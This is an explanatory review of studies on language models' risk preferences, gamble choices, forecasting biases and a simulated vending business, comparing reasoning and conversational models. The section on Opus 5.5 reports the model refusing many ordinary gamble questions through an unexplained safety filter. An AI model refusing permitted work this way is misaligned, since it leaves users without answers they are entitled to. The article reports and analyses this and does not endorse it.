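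Suppose x is a shop's daily sales relative to their average, and sales today are 50 units above it. If ρ is 0.6, the best forecast for tomorrow is 30 above average. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), who designed the task, found in *Overreaction in Expectations* that people forecast as if ρ were 0.85 when it was 0.6. In the shop example, they would forecast 42.5 instead of 30. When ρ was 0, so that today's value held no information about tomorrow's, people forecast as if it were 0.45, which gives 22.5 instead of 0. A shopkeeper who makes this mistake orders too much after a good day and too little after a bad one.

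Bini and colleagues showed each model a chart of 40 past values, asked for forecasts, added the next value and repeated this for five rounds. Only six of the twelve models accepted images and could take part. The next-value forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a ρ close to the true one. These models' smaller counterparts overestimated ρ, as people do, especially when the true ρ was low.

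The large models lost this accuracy when they forecast five steps ahead, where they too overestimated ρ. This matters for running a shop, because an order placed today may arrive several days later. Telling the large models what kind of formula generated the series, but not the value of ρ, also made their one-step forecasts more biased. The same information made no difference to people, and Afrouzi and colleagues found the bias even in MIT students who understood such processes.

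### Investing from a price chart

A second task tested preferences through a choice closer to a financial decision. Bini and colleagues showed each model a chart of one stock's price over 2017 and asked how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in it for the next twelve months, with the rest going into a safe bank account. They used 1,000 stocks and showed each chart to each model four times.

In the original experiment, people invested more when the eye-catching parts of the chart showed good returns. Bini and colleagues call this human-like because expected utility theory gives no extra weight to eye-catching days. They found that investment rose more with this "visual salience" in large models than in small ones, although the difference between OpenAI's two models was not significant on one of the two measures.

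The large models were more human-like only relative to the smaller ones. The smaller models' investments tended to fall as salience rose, and on the simpler measure, salience mostly just had less effect on the large models. The estimated effect was still slightly negative for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and positive only for Claude 3 Opus. The task did not score profits, so it cannot show whether the large models would have been worse investors.

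### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across all twelve models, rational answers rose by 4.3 points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. These gains are small, given that the large models gave human-like answers to at least half of the preference questions.

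Longer instructions did not help. On the three questions about gains, losses and small probabilities, adding four steps for calculating expected utility had no reliable effect. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, cut rational answers by 29 points compared with the single-sentence instruction. Bini and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to handle.

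Imitation may be a better explanation. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model the abstracts of research papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. One paper reported that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily, another 1.31 times and a third 1.07 times. The models' own choices showed more loss aversion when the abstract reported a stronger effect, even though the text described it as a bias. However, the prompt invited imitation by telling the models to answer using only the information provided, whereas Bini and colleagues' prompt told the models to do the opposite.

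### Two conjectures about the cause

Bini and colleagues suggest an explanation for each trend but tested neither. They suspect that preferences become more human-like because advanced models may rely more on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This could teach the models human preferences, including inconsistent ones. They suggest that beliefs become more accurate because more training data and computing power help a model identify the correct statistics.

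According to the paper, all twelve models were trained with human feedback, so the conjecture about preferences depends on the advanced models having had more of this training or a more effective kind, which the paper does not measure. Imitation could also explain the results, since a model that has learned more from descriptions of human choices has more to copy.

Later results suggest that the trend towards more human-like preferences did not continue. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the leading models of 2026 are generally closer to risk neutral than older ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, found that successive OpenAI models took more risks, as people do, but came to weigh losses less heavily than equal gains. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested a range of cognitive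 biases and found that every model's answers leaned on average away from the human mistake, except in anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

The way a question presents its options still matters, though. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments by producing a single token, without reasoning first. The models ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option within the list or adding a plainly worse third option could change how strongly they preferred one investment to another. Ge and colleagues found that the choices of models with reasoning training hardly depend on whether a prompt describes gains or losses, so these models may avoid at least the contradiction in the $1,000/$2,000 pair.

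## Reasoning training and choices between gambles

None of the models in Bini and colleagues' study had reasoning training, so the study cannot show whether that training changes how a model chooses. Ge and colleagues gave the same gambles to 20 models, some with reasoning training and some without, and 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were leading systems, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have also taken business tests. Seven were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and six were copies of the open Olmo models saved partway through training.

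All the questions came from three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Gamble A | Gamble B | Expected values (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00, 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000, 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70, 0.80 |

The pairs resemble gambles from classic psychology experiments, but Ge and colleagues changed the numbers so that models were less likely to have memorised the answers. Each pair also had a version with losses, in which the gamble that had the higher expected value became the worse choice. This gave six questions with stated odds. Another 48 questions listed each gamble's past payoffs instead of its odds. Ge and colleagues asked all 54 with the options in both orders and with three different instructions about explaining the choice, for a total of 324 questions. They put each question to every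 model ten times.

### Two groups of models

For each question, Ge and colleagues measured how often a model picked a given gamble, then correlated these rates with the choices that maximise expected value. The three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) had correlations between 0.86 and 1. The four leading conversational models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5) were all below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because people tend to depart from expected value on gambles of this kind.

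The conversational models did not choose much like people either. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose choices had a correlation of 0.42 with human choices. The models resembled each other far more, with correlations usually about 0.9 between two models from the same group and 0.6 or less between two from different groups. The split between groups also remained after small changes to the prompt's wording.

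A low correlation with expected value can reflect caution rather than error. The cautious chooser from earlier, whose utility is the square root of the payoff, would pick gamble B in the first two pairs of gains and so disagree with the benchmark both times. But the conversational models also often changed their choice when the two gambles swapped places, which no attitude to risk can justify. The reasoning models' choices hardly changed with the order.

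The conversational models were also more sensitive to the switch from gains to losses, but this is weaker evidence against them. Under Ge and colleagues' consistency score, a chooser who takes the sure 3,500 as a gain must avoid it as a loss to count as consistent. However, someone who dislikes uncertainty might choose the sure amount both times without breaking any axiom of expected utility. People were closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones on both order and framing.

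### The same model with different training

The leading models differ in too many ways to show what caused the split. The open models are better evidence because they come in pairs of the same size from the same developer.

To compare them, Ge and colleagues fitted a formula to each model's choices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(A) − u(B))))

Here P(A) is the probability of choosing gamble A, and u(A) and u(B) are the values the chooser places on the two gambles. The parameter β measures decisiveness. When β is 0, the chooser picks at random. As β rises, the chooser more reliably picks the gamble it values more, even when the difference in value is small. Ge and colleagues estimated β separately for gains and losses and kept both estimates between 0.01 and 1,000.

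These numbers are easier to read as choices. The next table shows how often a risk-neutral chooser would pick the gamble with the higher expected value, if the largest payoff in each pair counts as 1:

| Decisiveness | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 215 | 68% | 100% | 96% |
| 57 | 55% | 100% | 69% |
| 7 | 51% | 67% | 52% |

A chooser with a decisiveness of 57 gets the easy second pair right but comes close to guessing on the first, where the expected values differ by about 1%.

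These are the estimates for the open models when the question stated the odds:

| Model | Training | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematical | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | conversational | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B Think | reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

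In all three pairs, the version with mathematical or reasoning training was far more decisive and much closer to the expected-value maximiser. The two conversational Qwen models chose between losses more or less at random, as did the human participants as a group, whose estimates were 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses. The models in each pair are the same size, so size cannot explain these differences. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups. Larger models tended to resemble the expected-value maximiser more than smaller ones did, but Qwen3-30B Thinking came closer to it than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a leading conversational model.

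It is less clear which part of the training matters. The Olmo models were trained first by supervised learning from worked answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues saw no systematic effect of the second or third stage and suspect that the first is responsible. After supervised learning alone, Olmo-3-7B Think already had a decisiveness of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. But 1,000 is the maximum the method allows, so these questions left almost no room to detect a benefit from reinforcement learning.

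The questions with lists of payoffs left more room for improvement, and the second stage, training on pairs of answers, seems to have mattered there. The same model's decisiveness for gains rose from 21.7 after supervised learning to 1,000 after the second stage. For the larger Olmo-3-32B Think, it rose from 418 to 1,000. Supervised learning may be enough for gambles with stated odds but not for harder versions of the same task.

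The two Olmo models also share some training, which affects how to read the comparison. Developers started the conversational version from the reasoning version as it stood after supervised learning, so it had already learned from the reasoning examples. After its own supervised stage, its decisiveness was 309 for gains and 130 for losses, lower than that of the model it started from. Its later training seems to have undone part of the effect of those examples.

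*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared the written answers of reasoning models with those of ordinary ones from seven families on general benchmarks. The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses, against 3–15% for the others, and they tested hypotheses and admitted uncertainty more often. On two of the benchmarks, planning and keeping track of the goal were about equally common in both groups. A gamble with stated odds mostly requires checking a calculation, while running a shop also requires planning.

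### Gambles shown as past payoffs

Ge and colleagues came closest to a shopkeeper's task of judging from past sales in the 48 questions that listed past payoffs. Instead of reading that a gamble has a 70% chance of paying $100, the model might see 20 past results, 15 of $100 and five of nothing. Some lists had 100 results.

Psychologists have long known that people choose differently in these two situations. One of the most robust findings, described by Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, is that people who learn from experience behave as if they give rare events too little weight. People in those experiments usually try the options themselves, whereas Ge and colleagues' models only read a list, so they did not have to decide which option to try next.

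Lists are also harder because a small sample can mislead. In the first pair, gamble B has the lower expected value, but it has the higher average in nearly half of all samples of 20. Choosing well therefore requires working from the payoffs in the list.

These are the decisiveness estimates for the leading models and for people:

| Chooser | Stated odds: gains | Stated odds: losses | Past payoffs: gains | Past payoffs: losses |
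|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 802 | 460 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 711 | 1,000 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 | 857 | 147 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 244 | 4.81 | 23 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 181 | 149 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 42 | 2.61 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
| People | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 remained close to the expected-value maximiser. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved further from it but was still far more decisive than any conversational model. The conversational models became much less decisive in nearly every case, and their choices moved well away from expected value. People, by contrast, came slightly closer to expected value when they saw past payoffs.

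The open reasoning models did worse than the leading ones. Ge and colleagues report that nearly all the open models moved sharply away from expected value when they had to read a list. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's decisiveness fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to 0.82 for losses. It had apparently learned in training to calculate with stated probabilities but not to work them out from data.

The other open reasoning models remained decisive. Qwen3-30B Thinking scored 668 for gains and 585 for losses, and Olmo-3-7B Think scored 1,000 and 466. A decisive model may still not choose by expected value, because the formula also allows for attitudes to risk and for giving small probabilities too much weight. Olmo-3-7B Think's choices fitted the formula almost perfectly, but with settings that describe caution about gains and too much weight on small probabilities. It seems to have followed a stable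 rule other than choosing the higher expected value.

The length of the lists was probably not the problem, since even 100 payoffs take up only a small part of what these models can read at once. Many models chose more rationally with 100 payoffs than with 20.

### Asking a model to reason

Prompting a model to reason is much cheaper than training it to, but the results are less consistent. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to expected value, while asking for a short mathematical explanation often moved them further away again. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two of the open reasoning models hardly changed under any instruction. Ge and colleagues did not control whether the models explained before or after choosing, and an explanation written after the choice cannot have influenced it.

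Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before they chose between two investments. They then measured position bias, which is how much a model favours an option for being listed first. Dividing this by the model's sensitivity to returns gives the bias in more familiar terms, as the extra expected return that would have about the same effect as being listed first:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
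|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 point | −1.9 points |

With reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B favoured the first investment as if its expected return were about 14 percentage points higher. The bias grew in three of the four models. In Qwen3-8B it reversed, but that may have little to do with reasoning, because its bias also turned negative without reasoning when Buchanan and Foster used a different selection of investments.

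Reasoning made all four models respond more strongly to differences between the investments. It made two models less risk-averse and two more so. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a model may favour an option because of the option's position and then write a justification for it.

In the tests without reasoning, an option's position mattered only when the choice was close. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons. When the two were about equally good by the model's own standards, position decided 42% of the choices. A model with this bias would therefore rarely buy something plainly worse, but it might choose between similar suppliers by their order in a list.

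These results are consistent with the evidence from the paired models, because Buchanan and Foster changed only the prompt, and a prompt can make a model write out its reasoning without improving that reasoning.

### What three pairs of gambles can show

With only three pairs of gambles, each model faced just six different questions when the odds were stated, counting gains and losses separately. If a model agreed with the expected-value maximiser on five of them and always disagreed on the sixth, its correlation would fall from 1 to 0.71. A few questions could account for much of the gap between the two groups. Ge and colleagues' statistical checks show that the split was not due to chance variation in the models' answers, but not that other gambles would have produced it.

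The small number of questions also makes the estimates of risk attitude unreliable. For GPT-5.1, the main estimate of the risk parameter is 0.87, where 1 means risk neutral and lower values mean more caution. But the paper's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which would make the model risk seeking. The main estimate and the values in that interval predict nearly the same choices on these gambles. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the fitted values as precise.

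Tak and colleagues used a much wider range of gambles. They combined four sure amounts, eight probabilities and ten differences in expected value, for 320 combinations in total. For example, a model might choose between $20 for sure and a 40% chance of $55, whose expected value of $22 is 10% higher. The prompts contained no instruction to maximise money.

When models answered without thinking first, their choices often barely depended on which option had the higher expected value. Models that thought first switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more. The thinking and non-thinking versions of Olmo-3-7B differ in this way in both studies, so their result does not depend on the three pairs of gambles that Ge and colleagues used.

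Qwen3's smaller models can answer with thinking turned on or off. The parameters are the same both ways, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the text written before the answer. Turning thinking on made the models' choices follow expected value much more closely. For these models, at least, training was not enough without written reasoning. This fits with Mikaelson and colleagues' observation that models' cautious choices went with written reasoning that considered more than expected value.

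The reasoning a model writes does not always determine its answer, though. In one example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote at length about whether it could receive money at all, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

Thinking also left some economic mistakes uncorrected. Qwen3-4B, the model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely, stated lower prices for selling an object than for buying it. People usually do the reverse. A shopkeeper who used these prices would lose money on every item. Other thinking models showed a similar pattern. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to ask for too little.

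The same model needed less compensation to wait for money as the delay grew longer, which makes no economic sense. The larger Qwen3-8B did not make this mistake. Most models strongly preferred a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, with or without thinking. A model running a business might rate a new product below an old one only because it has no sales figures for the new one.

Thinking models also responded more to emotional prompts. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When they told it to act angry, it took more gambles, including some with an expected value below the sure amount. In its reasoning, the model often treated the emotion as an instruction to follow. A model that calculates well can still choose badly if its prompt leads it to ignore the calculation.

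Models can also learn to choose by expected value without reasoning training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that further training on multiple-choice questions about financial and operational risks could change a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B directly to be almost risk neutral. On their measure, where 0 is risk neutral, its risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.000087. The model also almost stopped favouring one of two identical investments because of its position. It still answered with a single token, so it had learned to do very well on this kind of question without learning to work through a problem at length.

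## Five generations of OpenAI models and the move to expected value

OpenAI's models have also become closer to risk-neutral from one release to the next. Mikaelson and colleagues measured this by offering each model a choice between a guaranteed amount, from 5 to 15 tokens, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. In the basic prompt, they told the model to assess which option was better for it but didn't tell it to maximise its tokens, so it could still choose cautiously.

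### Why 9.49 counts as risk neutral

Mikaelson and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the share of times a model chooses each sure amount over the gamble. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model always takes the gamble over a sure 9 tokens or less, and always takes the sure amount when it is 10 or more, the share jumps from 0 to 100% between 9 and 10, so the certainty equivalent is about 9.5.

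The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer either option when the sure amount is also 10. It scores about 9.5 if it always takes the sure amount there, about 10.5 if it always gambles, and 10 if it does each half the time. A score of 9.5 is therefore consistent with risk neutrality, although it looks slightly cautious.

When a gamble and a safe option have the same expected value, models usually choose the safe option. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most of the nine models tested took the gamble in only 10.8–38.1% of such trials. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 56.6%.

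The test is too coarse to rule out mild caution, because a model that valued the gamble at 9.2 tokens would make the same eleven choices. The 95% interval for this pattern runs from 9.02 to 9.98. A second test by Mikaelson and colleagues gives better evidence because its sure amounts were only 2.5% of the gamble's expected value apart. GPT-5.6 Sol was still risk neutral in that test when the gamble was worth $10 on average.

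### The trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

The full-size models' average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1, then only to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Ge and colleagues class GPT-4.1 as a conversational model and GPT-5.1 as a reasoning model, so the larger first rise fits their finding that reasoning training moves choices towards expected value. However, OpenAI may have changed many other things between those two releases.

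The smaller models moved towards risk neutrality less directly. The nano models became more cautious, with scores falling from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. The mini models rose from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in the next, GPT-4.1. Mikaelson and colleagues describe 10.02 as risk seeking, but a risk-neutral model that split its choices evenly at 10 tokens would score almost the same. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

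Answers also became steadier. Mikaelson and colleagues measured how much the certainty equivalent varied when they repeated the same prompt and when they changed details such as the order of the options or the answer format. Both kinds of variation mostly shrank from one generation to the next, and larger models varied less than smaller ones in every generation. The exceptions were among the nano and mini models around GPT-5.4, and the researchers have no explanation for them.

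They then ran a longer version of the test on four leading models of 2026. The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent varied, in tokens:

| Model | Repeated runs | Order of options | Questions together or separate | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

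The paper labels these numbers "stability", but they are spreads, so a higher number means a less stable model. One sentence mistakenly says that Opus 5 is "substantially more stable" than the others, when it is less stable. Putting all the questions in one prompt instead of asking them separately changed Opus 5's certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens, on a gamble worth 10.

The longer test also presented the same information in 37 ways, including versions in the style of a legal contract and a detective story. Another 31 versions added details to the prompt, such as that it was a Tuesday or that a financial advisor would review the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not shift at all, while Opus 5 shifted by about 0.9 tokens on each set. These figures leave out the 20% of versions that produced the most unusual answers, so they make every model look somewhat steadier than it was.

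The four leading models used their default reasoning settings, while the fifteen OpenAI models ran with built-in reasoning off. According to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol*, Sol roughly corresponds to the full-size tier of earlier GPT-5 families, and users can set its reasoning effort to "none". The score of 9.49 therefore reflects the full-size model's performance without extended reasoning.

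### Do newer models follow a rule?

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that one change explains both trends. If newer models calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one, they will be risk neutral. Their choices will also be consistent, because 0.5 × 20 is 10 whether the prompt is written like a contract or a detective story. A model that relies on an overall impression of the two options could change its choice when the wording changes.

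If this is right, making the calculation easier should move older models closer to risk neutrality. They were indeed less cautious when they could explain their reasoning before answering, and when all eleven sure amounts appeared in one prompt.

The second result has another possible explanation, though. A model that sees every amount from 5 to 15 could switch at 10 simply because it is the middle amount, without calculating anything. Elsewhere in the paper, Mikaelson and colleagues explain that they normally ask each question separately so that models can't use the range as a reference. The effect of reasoning first is better evidence, because reasoning gives the model no new information about the range.

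If the explanation is right, a model should also be less steady when it departs from expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with realistic scenarios, and the prediction only partly held. In three cautious cases where the bad outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue, rewording the prompt moved the switching point by 15–24% of the range of payoffs. In three others, where the bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank, it moved by only 1–6%, although the models were just as far from expected value. A rule like "never let the bank fail" gives the same answer under any wording, as expected value does. Steady answers therefore suggest that a model is following some clear rule, which need not be expected value.

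The models' written replies are more direct evidence of what changed. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, such as GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5. They collected 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Two AI models from other developers then sorted the reasons given, with the name of the model that wrote each reply hidden.

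Most of the older models had done the arithmetic. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies. Miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of any model's departures, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. More often, the older models gave the details of the story more weight than the expected value. For example, a manager might know that a risky crop yields more on average and still choose the safe one because farmers need to eat.

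Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario was higher in newer models across all seven families, and in OpenAI's it rose from 35% to 93%. So, at least in these scenarios, models changed mainly in what they did with the expected value, and much less in whether they could compute it.

This is less clear for OpenAI's models than for the others. GPT-4o gave an expected value in only 52% of the replies where its choice departed from it. It gave one in 54% of all its replies, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6, so the newer model may both calculate expected value more often and follow the result more often. Mikaelson and colleagues also acknowledge that a written explanation may leave out what produced the choice.

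The trend isn't universal either. GLM-5.2 is more cautious than GLM-4.6, and Llama 4 Maverick is more cautious than Llama 3.3 on gambles with no story attached. For an even chance of $400 or nothing, GLM-5.2's choices implied a certainty equivalent of about $65, compared with about $190 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whose money, and how much

A model that runs a business usually does so for someone else. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore repeated the token gamble and told nine models that the tokens would go to the model itself, to a person or to another AI system. These are the certainty equivalents for five of them:

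| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Kimi K3 and Opus 5 gave up about a fifth of the gamble's expected value when they chose for a person. The prompt asked them to estimate the person's preferences, so their choice could be a reasonable guess about what most people want. But it would reduce average profit for an owner who wanted to maximize it and never said so.

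When Mikaelson and colleagues added that each of the person's tokens was worth $10, Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by another 0.67 tokens. Seven of the models were more cautious, by 0.27 to 1.42 tokens, when they chose for a person with money at stake than when they chose for themselves with no money involved. GPT-5.6 Sol did not change.

Larger sums did change GPT-5.6 Sol's choices. In the stakes test, each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The next table shows roughly how much expected value each model would give up to avoid the gamble:

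| Model | Gamble worth $10 on average | Gamble worth $10 million on average | Sure amount equal to the $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |

The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so none of these models needed to calculate it, but they still turned down the option that was worth more on average. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake.

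Under expected utility theory, it can be rational to grow more cautious as the stakes rise. Someone with $1 million in savings whose utility is the logarithm of their total wealth would be almost exactly risk neutral about the $10 gamble, but would accept about $8.8 million instead of the largest gamble, giving up 12% of its expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices look much like this. Sonnet 5's choices don't fit this pattern, because it gives up a dollar to avoid a $10 gamble, which makes little sense for anyone with savings.

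Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the leading models may have picked up this pattern from human behaviour in their training data, or that safety training makes them more careful when more is at stake. They did not test either idea. An owner who tries a model with a small budget may find that it becomes more cautious with a large budget.

### The pension fund

The realistic scenarios placed similar gambles in settings such as medicine, farming or an AI system's own computing power. Most models stayed close to risk neutral. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen scenarios, meaning it gave up more than 20% of the expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse in only one, about a teachers' pension fund.

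In this scenario, the model manages the fund and must choose between two investments for the next decade. One pays a fixed return, which Mikaelson and colleagues varied. The other has an even chance of paying 12% or 2% a year. Its average is 7%, so the benchmark counts a model as cautious if it accepts a fixed return below that.

But returns compound. After ten years, each dollar in the risky fund has become either $3.11 or $1.22, for an average of $2.16. A fixed return would have to be about 8% a year to match that average. A manager who accepted a fixed 7.5% would therefore be maximizing the expected value of the annual return, but not of the final fund.

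A pension fund has promised to pay specific amounts, so both averages may be the wrong measure for it. Suppose it needs $1.60 in ten years for every dollar it has now. A fixed 5% produces $1.63 and always meets that target, while the risky fund misses it half the time. If the pension fund needs $1.90 instead, the fixed 5% always falls short, and only the risky fund can reach the target. The scenario doesn't say how much the pension fund owes, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which choice is right.

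Offered a choice between a gamble and a fixed 5%, Opus 5 took the 5% in one reply because retirees could not absorb a bad decade. In another reply it gambled, partly because 5% would fall short of what such funds typically need. Either choice could be sensible, but a fund manager who switches between them without new information is hard to rely on.

The reply that followed expected value also contained a mathematical mistake. According to it, even a very cautious investor (with a risk-aversion coefficient of 10, where 0 is risk neutral) would value the gamble as highly as a fixed return of about 5.9%. That is correct for a single year, but in the scenario one draw determines the return for the whole decade. The same formula applied to the final amount gives about 2.8%, below the fixed 5%. The benchmark would still count this reply as the rational one. The cautious reply used a coefficient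 of 5 and correctly concluded that the fixed return was better.

Investment questions seem to make other models cautious too. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were risk-averse when choosing between portfolios, though they had to answer without reasoning first.

Opus 5 departed furthest from expected value in a scenario about its own independence. It chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review rather than take an even chance of making 80 or 10, which averages 45. It explained that human oversight catches its mistakes, so more independence was not something to maximise. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose certain option was 34 instead of 14, compared 34 with the gamble's average of 45 and gambled. Opus 5 had good reason to reject the benchmark's assumption that a higher number is better.

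### Opus 5.5 and its refusals

Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. It refused every question about tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no stated use, and 69% of those about tokens for a person. In the realistic scenarios, it refused 70% of questions about AI systems and 33% of those about human affairs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the nearly 36,000 questions Mikaelson and colleagues asked them.

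The refusals seem to have depended more on the prompt's wording than on the decision itself. In the scenario about independence, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, but only 1% when it described the sure option first. It also refused up to a third of questions about some gambles presented without a story. The refusals came from a safety filter that returns no explanation, so Mikaelson and colleagues could not find the cause.

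They left the model out of their main analysis, but in their introduction they describe it as showing "more extreme risk aversion". The refusals do not support this, because a model that refuses has not chosen the sure amount. In a business, a cautious manager would still place a small order, unlike one who refuses to decide.

### Why earlier models seemed to become more human-like

Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger models broke the rules of expected utility more often, which seems to contradict this trend. Part of the explanation is that their newest models date from 2024, before the large step from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1. Preferences could have become more human-like up to that point and less human-like afterwards.

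The two studies also asked about different things. Three of Bini and colleagues' six preference questions concern gambles with known odds, and the other three concern a discount, unknown odds and waiting for money. With four large models, each group has twelve combinations of model and question. The models gave mostly human-like answers in five of the twelve for known odds and in ten of the twelve for the rest. Human-like answers were therefore more common on questions that the token gamble does not test, and newer models might still give them there.

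The studies also define "rational" differently. Bini and colleagues count only the sure option as rational in the $1,000/$2,000 pair, so a risk-neutral model passes that question only if it breaks ties by choosing the sure option, as GPT-5.6 does with tokens. They also had their models choose before explaining, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models were more cautious when they answered in that order.

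The studies partly agree on the effect of model size. Among older OpenAI models, larger ones were not reliably closer to expected value. In the GPT-4.1 generation, for example, the mini model's certainty equivalent was 10.02 and the full-size model's was 7.57, so the larger model was further from risk neutrality. By GPT-5.6, size made little difference.

Bini and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback was making preferences more human-like. The later trend does not disprove this, because human feedback could still have that effect while reasoning training has a stronger opposite one. Some human-like patterns remain. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, formulas from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, fitted the choices of eight of the nine models better than the alternatives tested. But these models weighed losses only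 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as gains, whereas people weigh them about twice as heavily.

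## Vending-Bench: a simulated year of trading

Unlike the token gamble, which gives models the odds, Vending-Bench tests whether they can find out what sells, what it costs and whom to trust, as a shopkeeper must. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who founded the testing company Andon Labs, published the first version in February 2025. The models it tested are long out of date, but the results compare a reasoning model with conversational ones and include each model's worst run. A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, followed in November 2025 and now has scores for more than 60 models.

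### The first version

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models. For comparison, one person with no earlier knowledge of the game played for five hours through a chat window, writing emails and choosing tools as a model would. The person and each model started with $500.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
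| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
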